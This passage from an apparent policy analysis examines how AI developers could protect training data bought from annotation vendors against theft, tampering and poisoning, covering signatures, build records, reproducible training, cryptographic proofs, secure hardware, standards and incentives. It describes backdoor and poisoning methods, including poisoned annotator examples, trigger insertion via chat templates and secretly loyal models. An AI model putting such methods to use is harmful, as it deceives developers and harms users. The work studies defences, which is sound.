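A developer that orders 2,000 examples about medicines from a vendor first decides what to send. Annotators need the guidelines and perhaps some bad answers, but not the model's name, its release date or the guidelines for other subjects. If the bad answers came from real conversations, staff can rewrite the questions to remove personal details.

In a controlled workspace, the pharmacist logs in to the developer's own platform and sees one task at a time. She cannot download files or share links to them, though she can still photograph the screen with a phone. Her account covers only the medicines project, so someone who steals her password learns nothing about other projects. A vendor with several clients can also give each client its own storage and reviewers.

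The software that carries finished examples to the developer needs credentials too. A narrow credential might let it add files to one folder but not read, alter or delete what is already there. Credentials can also be set to expire. One of the stolen keys that Wiz tracked gave a thief 30 hours of use, and a one-hour limit would have prevented nearly all of it.

When the batch arrives, the developer can keep the original on write-once storage, which nobody can edit, and let engineers work on a copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this, along with logging every filter and edit and requiring two people to approve any change to a dataset. If poisoned data turns up, investigators can compare the copy with the original to see whether it came with the batch or someone added it afterwards. They also suggest planting known malicious examples to check that the data filters still catch them. If one gets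 through, someone may have weakened the filter.

Two people should approve the release as well. In a separate essay, Banerjee warns that an attacker with access to the servers running the finished model could replace its weights with poisoned ones, making earlier precautions with the data irrelevant. Regularly comparing the deployed weights with the approved version guards against this.

Approval by two people works only if both can judge what they are approving. Two engineers who receive 2,000 new examples will probably check the format and the number of files, not whether the maximum dose of ibuprofen is correct. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior executives can often override security controls, so the rule may not bind the most powerful insiders.

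### What the controls cost

According to Banerjee and Aarne, many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that keep companies from adopting them. They don't estimate how much productivity is lost. As a rough illustration, if a data team makes 30 changes a day and a second person spends ten minutes reviewing each, approvals take five hours a day. Urgent fixes at night are also delayed until the second person is awake to approve them.

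Some controls can also make the work worse. A pharmacist annotating data who cannot open a drug reference in another window will rely on memory or use her phone. If a developer separates the teams that build its data filters, no single insider knows how to evade all of them, but the teams also learn less from one another and may build poorer filters.

Complete training records take up a lot of space. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 14 petabytes, before counting the other information an auditor might want. Saving it every 1,000 steps would take an affordable 14 terabytes but leave no record of the weights at the steps in between.

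### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that is often 256 bits long. Changing "1,200 mg" to "2,400 mg" in one example gives the whole batch a different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore hash the batch on arrival and again just before training, then compare the two hashes to see whether anything has changed.

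A hash does not show who made a file, and an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature addresses both problems. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Its software signs the hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the hash.

The vendor can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each of the 2,000 examples separately, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until one hash remains. Anyone who has the final hash can check that the pharmacist's example was in the batch without seeing the other 1,999. They need only that example and 11 other hashes, because 2¹¹ is just over 2,000.

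Models usually consist of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a single list of the hashes of all these files. The paper also divides the statements people might sign into the kinds below.

| Kind of statement | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "This is the batch we delivered" | The answers were false when the vendor signed |
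| Provenance | "We trained this model on these batches" | The developer also used another batch |
| Property | "This model scored 92% on this safety test" | The developer ran the test dishonestly |

A valid signature commits the signer to a statement but does not guarantee that the statement is true. CoSAI argues that signatures are still valuable because customers who catch a false statement know whom to stop trusting.

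If the vendor signs a batch on delivery, an intruder who edited its database the day before gets a genuine signature on the altered examples. CoSAI therefore advises signing a file as soon as possible after it is created and checking the signature as late as possible before anyone uses the file. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the problem of stolen keys by issuing short-lived certificates and recording each signature in a public log. These measures would not have helped against the October release of LiteLLM, which the project's own system signed.

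Many publishers sign only a model's weights and leave out the template, a small file that adds standard text around each user's message. An attacker could alter the template to insert a backdoor's trigger into every conversation, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on this gap and fails if the publisher signs the entire release and the user checks all of it.

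### How many publishers sign their models

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for model signatures from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of free software. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signed each upload with the identity of the user's account. This requires no effort from publishers, but a thief who takes over an account also gets valid signatures.

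The most detailed count of signatures on a model hub predates the new format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes to models on Hugging Face in 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of them, and the site recognised only 296 of those signatures as valid. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but more than a quarter of those signatures failed verification, mostly because keys were missing or expired.

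Requirements seem to affect signing rates more than major attacks do. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest of its kind, had no noticeable effect on signing, but signing on PyPI fell after the site removed features that encouraged it. Newer counts may look better, but someone also has to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking a signature when a server downloads a model "remains manual".

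### Build records and lists of ingredients

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scheme for recording how a publisher built a program. Its first build level requires the publisher to provide a record of the build. The second requires a hosted service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and prevent it from accessing the signing key. Google (2023) proposed extending these records to models, so that a developer who finds a flaw in a training library could quickly identify which models to retrain.

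SLSA was designed for programs, whose source code is usually small enough to read. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where training data came from. They propose an automatic gate that checks the signed records of each model, dataset and library, then admits it, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to inspect. They have not yet reported any tests of the gate, and they acknowledge that a backdoored model could have faultless records. No one seems to have published a count of models with SLSA records.

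An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its datasets, licence and base model. If someone discovers that a public dataset has been poisoned, these lists would let users search for every model trained on it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, which overstates how much the publishers documented because the tool itself fills in the required technical fields. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and just 211 lists contained a description that was more than a placeholder.

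Less popular models have even worse records. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the site declared their training datasets. Publishers also decide what these declarations say, and a dataset's name doesn't identify the exact version.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to give datasets Content Credentials, which are signed labels originally intended for photographs and video. The labels can reveal that someone has tampered with a dataset. It is unclear how many dataset suppliers use them.

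### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a claim about training is to train the model again on the declared data and compare the weights. Ordinary training rarely gives exactly the same weights twice, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different GPUs add in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor who gets slightly different weights cannot tell whether rounding or hidden data caused the difference.

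Even a simple conversion, such as compressing a model, can be hard to repeat. Many people run compressed copies of models, often made by someone other than the original developer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to recreate a file exactly. In four unusually well-documented collections, the researchers identified two missing settings and then recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. The original developer's signature does not cover a compressed copy, and a signature from whoever made the copy doesn't show that it is faithful to the original.

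Special software can keep additions in a fixed order. *Verde* (2025) describes one such library, RepOps, which made training a Llama model with 1 billion weights about 60% slower. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used RepOps throughout the pretraining of a model the same size. The project published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer and get identical weights. But its main calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, the project trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and its model did worse on standard tests.

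An auditor can save money by repeating only parts of a training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers give an auditor their data, code and checkpoints. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer secretly used other data in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 100 random segments has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer cheated in only one segment, the chance drops to 10%. This is a serious weakness because one segment can easily hold a few hundred poisoned examples.

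Developers may also refuse to show an auditor their data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer hands over only hashes at first. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on a small, isolated group of computers that both trust, without the auditor ever seeing the raw data.

Hospitals that outsource their training could instead hire two companies to do the same job with RepOps. If the resulting weights differ, a referee compares the two runs at their halfway point, then at the halfway point of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, the referee can find the first disputed step with about 20 comparisons and repeats only that step. This at least doubles the cost, and it fails if the two companies collude.

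Repeating the training exactly can also confirm that a hired company used the random numbers its client supplied, which would rule out the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random numbers. It cannot reveal poisoning in the declared data, because training on the same data produces the same poisoned model.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents later changes to the data or weights. The developer then rewrites the training step as whole-number arithmetic, mostly very long sums.

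A method called sumcheck lets the developer prove each sum without making the checker add it up. A sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the developer must answer consistently with its previous answers. A developer who started with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself. For operations that are not sums, the developer proves that each result appears in a table of correct answers.

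*VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) apply such proofs to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer prove a model's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them.

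| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights | 13 billion weights | About 249 seconds per step, plus 554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The same, with rules about the data's source | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on the auditor's test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on a 512-token text |

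Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps on the largest model might therefore take four minutes without proofs and nearly three days with them, or more than nine days if each step also needs new commitments. Checking is much faster. A laptop can check the final proof from Verifiable Fine-Tuning in about a fifth of a second. This overhead might be acceptable for a hospital's small fine-tuning job, but pretraining a large model changes all the weights and takes far more computation.

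A developer can prove that it used a committed dataset without showing that the dataset is clean. Proving a test score can also fail to reveal a backdoor, unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

Confidential computing uses special processors to create a protected area of memory that even the owner of the computer cannot normally read. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed report containing a hash of the software that started there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the data and weights on the GPU and to the links between GPUs.

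A hospital that hires a company to fine-tune a model could inspect the training program, calculate its hash, and release the decryption key for its patient records only to a machine whose attestation contains that hash. The company could then run the training without reading the records or swapping the program.

Confidential computing is much faster than a cryptographic proof. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the main slowdowns on Nvidia's H100 GPU come from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, and from a delay whenever the GPU starts a new piece of work. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so training on several H100s requires sending data between them by a slower route. Nvidia's next generation of GPUs encrypts both the memory and the links.

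The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists earlier attacks on Nvidia GPUs that used electromagnetic signals, shared caches and weak separation between customers on one GPU. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, used a device that costs less than $1,000 to build and sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and an attacker with those keys can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. It requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company's own staff may have.

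### What the records cannot show about an annotator

Suppose the developer has taken all of these precautions, and the pharmacist's example still gives the wrong maximum dose of ibuprofen. The log shows that account 417 entered the dose on Tuesday afternoon and a reviewer's account accepted it two hours later. The example's hash stayed the same until training, so the developer can rule out tampering after delivery. It can also find the other 60 examples from account 417 and have a second pharmacist reread those instead of all 2,000. The vendor can keep the list that matches account numbers to names, so the developer never has to store the pharmacist's name.

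The log cannot show whether the error was deliberate, or even whether the pharmacist herself was using her account. A dishonest vendor could also invent the log before signing it, unless the work took place on the developer's platform. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into how data suppliers could credibly assure buyers that their data is sound.

With trustworthy records, a developer can also run the entire training dataset through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, as Banerjee suggests. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, the test will include it even if nobody knows what it is. This takes little compute for 2,000 purchased examples but a great deal for pretraining text. The test fails if the developer doesn't recognise the bad behaviour, and it can miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger may appear nowhere in the data.

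Evidence about honesty still has to come from other people's judgement, such as a second pharmacist's answer to the same question, given without seeing the first. The log can show that the second answer came from a different account, that the computer assigned the question at random, and that nobody opened the first answer beforehand, but not that the two accounts belong to different people.

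## Current security practice, standards and incentives

Developers could already require their annotation vendors to use narrow credentials, signed batches and write-once storage, but outsiders can rarely find out whether any developer does so. The breaches at Scale AI and Mercor exposed serious lapses, but the cases are not evidence of typical practice, because vendors that avoid lapses do not make the news. The claim that security practice is immature therefore also depends on surveys, published policies, independent ratings and official reviews, hardly any of which cover annotation vendors directly.

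### Surveys of practitioners

In the best-known survey, which is now old, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020) interviewed a person who built machine-learning models and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Of the 25 organisations that answered clearly, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models from attack (elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 25 of 28). Only five had working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware.

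The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would harm it most. Ten of the 28 chose data poisoning, the most common answer. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although 26 built their models with other people's toolkits or online services. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may still have worried about suppliers, but many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind those toolkits had already tested them against attacks. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed and excluded startups, which include several of today's annotation vendors.

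Later academic surveys have not replaced this one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers listed. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. They concluded that concern about attacks on models is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

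Twelve people are too few to support that contrast. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. It was 0.035 for one of the two questions about a background in security and 0.056 for one of the two about machine learning, just either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. The team ran six such tests, and a standard correction for running that many would lower the cut-off to about 0.008. Only the result for education in privacy would pass.

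Commercial polls are much larger but harder to interpret. In 2025 IO, a company that sells compliance software, commissioned a poll of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning. Researchers have struggled to find poison they planted themselves, so it is unclear how so many managers could know their data had been poisoned. Some may have counted suspected attacks, or junk that users typed into a feedback form. Few of the managers polled can work for developers of leading models, because there are so few such developers.

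The managers are better placed to judge how quickly their own organisations deployed AI. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 54% of them thought it was too quick.

Darktrace's *The Attack Surface* reports a survey of security staff in which 61% were concerned about exposure of sensitive data, 34% about poisoning and other threats to a model's integrity, and 23% about supply-chain risks in AI components. Darktrace sells security products, and the survey measured concern rather than actual protection. Still, the ranking fits the view that companies think about confidentiality first.

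The most relevant testimony about suppliers comes from one of the 15 industry interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025). The interviewee said that a company can visit a supplier's data centre and examine the systems, but still has to trust that they are secure, and so cannot assure its own clients of their security.

### Published policies, ratings and official reviews

Twelve AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework came first with 34%, Cohere's last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-performing peer on each criterion would score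 51%. Many of the low scores therefore reflect choices and not just the youth of the field. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit.

A company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. A developer could also, in principle, earn full marks for containment without ever checking whether someone had altered its training data, because Stelling and colleagues define containment as security that prevents people from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself out.

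The best-known independent rating has the same gap. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers using 37 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the indicators concerns suppliers of training data or how developers choose and check them, although the index used evidence up to 3 June, more than two months after the Mercor breach. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

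The grades partly update the picture from the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published or revised fuller frameworks, though the index's reviewers criticised all but xAI for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. A C+ for general safety is little evidence of how secure a folder of medical examples is at a vendor.

Governments can demand documents that a ratings organisation cannot, but they have made little public about developers' suppliers. The final report of the TrojAI programme is an official review, but it covers how well detectors work rather than what companies do. More information may come from external audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Brundage, Dreksler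 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had already proposed that outsiders use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. An auditor with that access could read vendor contracts, access logs and the results of checks on delivered data, which would reveal more than another survey.

### Why theft has a framework and tampering does not

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that the industry neglects integrity in particular. Companies already work hard to keep their services running, because outages cost them revenue. They also have a detailed guide to preventing the theft of model weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, which sets out five security levels according to the strength of the attacker a developer wants to resist.

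Banerjee and Aarne summarise the top three levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 3 should withstand a criminal group of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million. Level 4 should withstand an operation by a capable foreign intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. Level 5 should withstand the most capable states, which might commit 1,000 people for several years and close to $1 billion.

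Such levels are useful in a contract because both sides can look up what each level involves. A developer could, for example, require level 3 for any computer that holds its guidelines. There is no comparable scale for protection against tampering, so Banerjee and Aarne propose adding integrity protections to levels 3, 4 and 5.

The budgets would need some rethinking for annotation because they describe the effort of breaking in, which a dishonest annotator does not have to do. One person would need about seven weeks to produce ninety poisoned examples, and the vendor would pay for the work. Ninety examples are enough for the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during supervised fine-tuning. Level 3, as Banerjee and Aarne describe it, covers disgruntled employees, but it would also have to cover contractors whom nobody has met.

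Banerjee and Aarne also think that data used after pretraining probably gets less scrutiny than web text. They reason that developers know strangers try to poison the web, but may underestimate the risk from people with access to private datasets. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Vendors do check their data, though mainly for careless mistakes.

Banerjee and Aarne take too narrow a view of who could attack this data. They write that an attacker generally needs insider access to poison it because most of it comes from private sources. But thousands of contractors who don't work for the developer write such data, and an intruder at a vendor could edit it without entering the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend "heightened scrutiny" of data from firms such as Scale AI, but give the subject only a few lines.

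### What the main documents require of suppliers

Banerjee and Aarne write that no framework comparable to RAND's maps the threats to integrity or gives concrete guidance. They are right that integrity has no comparable set of security levels, but they somewhat understate the existing guidance.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track where data came from, check hashes, use digital signatures and look for poisoned records. Much of the guidance on poisoning concerns datasets collected from the web. The agencies also urge buyers to consider requiring data suppliers to certify formally that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. This would prompt vendors to think about whether their data is sound, but an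 honest vendor could sign without knowing about an intrusion.

NIST, the US standards body, defines the main kinds of poisoning and discusses countermeasures in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In SP 800-218A, its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, it advises developers to analyse training and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and to track the data's provenance where they can. Both documents are voluntary, although a customer can require them in a contract.

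The EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to guard against data poisoning where appropriate. They must also manage how they label and annotate data, and have written agreements with component suppliers. The rules for general-purpose models are looser. Providers must document the origin of their training data, and those whose models pose systemic risk must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. These providers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code's security measures mostly protect unreleased weights, but include checking training data for signs of tampering.

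California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

| Document | Binding? | Covers data vendors? | Covers poisoning? |
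|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA and partners) | No | Yes, through advice to their customers | Yes |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | No | Describes supply-chain attacks but sets no duties | Yes |
| NIST's SP 800-218A | No, unless a contract requires it | Partly, through provenance and requirements for third-party components | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Partly, through written agreements and rules on data management | Yes, by name |
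| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Only through documentation of data sources | Not by name |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Not specifically; it covers contractors with access to weights | Briefly |
| RAND's security levels | No | Only as a route to the weights | No; the subject is theft |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No | Changes to weights, but not to data |
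| Developers' safety frameworks | Self-imposed, with fines possible in California | Rarely | Rarely; they concentrate on theft |

The documents that cover poisoned data from suppliers in the most detail are voluntary. The binding rules for general-purpose models are so broad that a developer could comply without asking how its vendor assigns work. None of the documents limits how many labels one person may supply or requires vendors to distribute items at random, although both rules would cost little and would block several of the attacks described earlier.

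### Why companies underinvest

Speed is the simplest reason for weak security. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even talented security teams have limited resources and must not slow their company down in a competitive market. A vendor under the same pressure may have to find several hundred specialists within days, and each additional check on them delays the project. This pressure naturally leads to shortcuts, such as Scale sharing one link with thousands of freelancers.

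Developers can easily switch data vendors, which can both encourage and discourage investment in security. Meta could pause its work with Mercor within days because other firms sell similar data, and the risk of losing such a customer ought to make vendors careful. But a developer that can leave at any time has little reason to pay to fix security problems at a vendor it may not use next year, and the vendor may hesitate to build expensive protections for a customer that could soon leave.

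Buyers cannot reward careful firms when sellers keep their practices secret. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what sellers of AI systems tell public agencies about themselves. When asked about its training data, a maker of object-detection software replied that it had used proprietary methods "exceeding industry best-practice standards". This answer received the lowest of three scores for disclosure. A company selling writing software received the highest score for explaining that it trained on a random sample of text from free accounts, with personal details removed. Even from this answer, an agency cannot learn who labelled the text or who could have altered it.

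Much of the harm from a failure also falls on people outside the contract. The Mercor contractors whose identity documents may have leaked had no say in how the company installed software. If a poisoned chatbot gives dangerous advice about ibuprofen, the patient is the first to be harmed. Kannegieter adds that theft can discourage companies from investing in good data if competitors can get a stolen copy cheaply.

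The law does not clearly make whoever caused these costs pay for them. Banerjee and Aarne believe that US prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, against an employee who sabotaged a model for reasons unconnected with a foreign government. However, they know of no court that has tested that law against someone who had permission to use the system. An annotator who deliberately marks the worse answer as better would raise the same difficulty, because the vendor gave them access to mark answers. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but would have to prove that the marks were deliberate.

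The victim of a poisoning may also never notice a loss. Stolen data turns up for sale and ransomware locks the victim's computers, but a model with a backdoor can go on earning money. Some invented numbers show how this combines with the other causes. Suppose that better controls would cost a vendor $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of a serious poisoning from 2% to 1%. If a poisoning does $500 million of damage to the developer and its users, the controls prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, which is 2.5 times their cost.

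The vendor sees a different sum. If the developer has a 10% chance of discovering the poison and then a 50% chance of tracing it to the vendor, and the contract limits damages to $20 million, the controls save the vendor an average of

1% × 10% × 50% × $20 million = $10,000 a year

Raising the limit on damages to $500 million would increase this only to $250,000. In this example, liability alone cannot get the vendor to adopt the controls, because the vendor expects to go undetected. The developer would have to pay for the controls itself, or require them in the contract and inspect them.

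### The case that the risk is overstated

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an annotation vendor, or someone working through one, poisoned a leading model. The DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as proof that such attacks are already happening, did not involve a vendor and may not have been poisoning. Known attackers have stolen credentials, personal data and access to models. Security budgets are limited, so a company that spends its whole budget on hypothetical backdoors will leave these more common crimes unchecked.

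Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely attackers because tampering with a model pays badly for the skill it requires. They consider a scheme in which an attacker poisons a model that hedge funds use, so that it favours certain shares, and buys those shares beforehand. The attacker would have to predict how far the model influences trades, time the purchases correctly and avoid regulators' attention. This is harder than stealing a database, so criminals have good reason to prefer theft. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about states, followed by insiders, who may want influence more than money.

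Defenders also have advantages that do not depend on the attacker's motives. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, gives five reasons why a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than a model that develops harmful goals by accident:

- Defenders can copy the attacker's method and study the traces it leaves.
- The attacker will probably have to give instructions to an AI research system, and the developer can monitor those messages.
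- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every developer, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Once a developer catches an attacker, it can exclude that person and train the model again.
- Only a limited number of people are worth testing for as beneficiaries. Banerjee suggests about 25 with high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all technical insiders at the main developers.

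The last point could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In the earlier example of an auditor testing 1,000 names, cutting the list to 25 would reduce the number of conversations from two million to 50,000. The auditor would still have to guess what activates the loyalty.

Banerjee had senior executives and states in mind, and some of the advantages weaken when the attack comes through a vendor. An annotator who writes poisoned examples by hand sends no message to the developer's AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, so one intruder there might reach data for three models that are supposed to check one another. A culprit who rented their account from someone else is harder to exclude. The list of beneficiaries also grows if it has to include any company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product, such as a painkiller.

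Other parts of the essay suggest that vendors are a less serious threat than insiders. Banerjee expects an attacker to do best by acting near the end of training, because later training may erase the loyalty, and a vendor usually cannot control the training that follows its data. Creating a lasting loyalty may also require skills that few individuals have. Still, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss. Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, and is not confident that developers have the monitoring that the defenders' advantages depend on.

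The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to find and report an attack. If there had been ten successful poisonings, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against many crude attacks, which users would notice, but weak evidence against a few subtle ones. It is also not evidence that subtle attacks have happened. A developer can reasonably prioritize stolen keys and leaked documents while adopting inexpensive protections against tampering, especially since limiting access helps with both.

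### Proposed remedies

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test developers' defences with red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. They base this proposal on a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team exposed so many weaknesses that the exercise helped lead to what became US Cyber Command.

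Under one proposal, two kinds of team would test AI developers' security. Intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores and training systems, while specialist companies would start with some access and try to poison a model. The companies would work on a separate copy of the training system, since a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

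Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether a separate copy would be realistic enough, or how to test attacks on pretraining. Developers would also learn little about vendors from the exercise unless it included them. The red team would learn more by signing up as annotators, submitting harmless marked examples and counting how many reach the developer's dataset. This would be cheap and would test the identity checks, the reviewers and the developer's own filters together.

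Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where companies and government agencies would exchange reports of attacks. Developers already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but it lacks government participation and legal protection. Competitors who discuss how someone poisoned their data might worry about antitrust law, so Banerjee and Aarne ask for an explicit exemption. They suggest developers, cloud companies and security agencies as members but don't list annotation vendors, although a vendor with several large customers may be the first to see the same attack aimed at all of them.

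Shared reports help only if somebody has noticed the attack, and for some attacks they must also arrive quickly. One thief tested stolen keys within half an hour, so a monthly bulletin would not have helped the victims. A slow report could still help against poisoning, because developers keep their datasets and can search them for a trigger that another company has found.

According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress is considering three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Evaluating a finished model is a poor way to find a narrow backdoor, so a regulator concerned about tampering would also need access to records of the training data.

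Kannegieter proposes federal security help for data vendors, including testing, warnings about specific threats, and support after a breach. The NSA already offers cybersecurity services to defence contractors, and the FBI advises private companies on how spies might infiltrate them. Kannegieter argues that expert data is now important enough to the American lead in AI to deserve similar protection.

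Government help would be most useful to small vendors that cannot afford a security team. It is harder to justify for Mercor, which raised $750 million in November and can pay for its own security. American vendors also sell to Chinese developers, the competitors that worry Kannegieter most, so the government would be protecting some of those developers' training data too. It could limit its help to vendors that keep each client's data separate and report incidents promptly. Those conditions would give other customers some evidence of a vendor's security, which they now have to take on trust.
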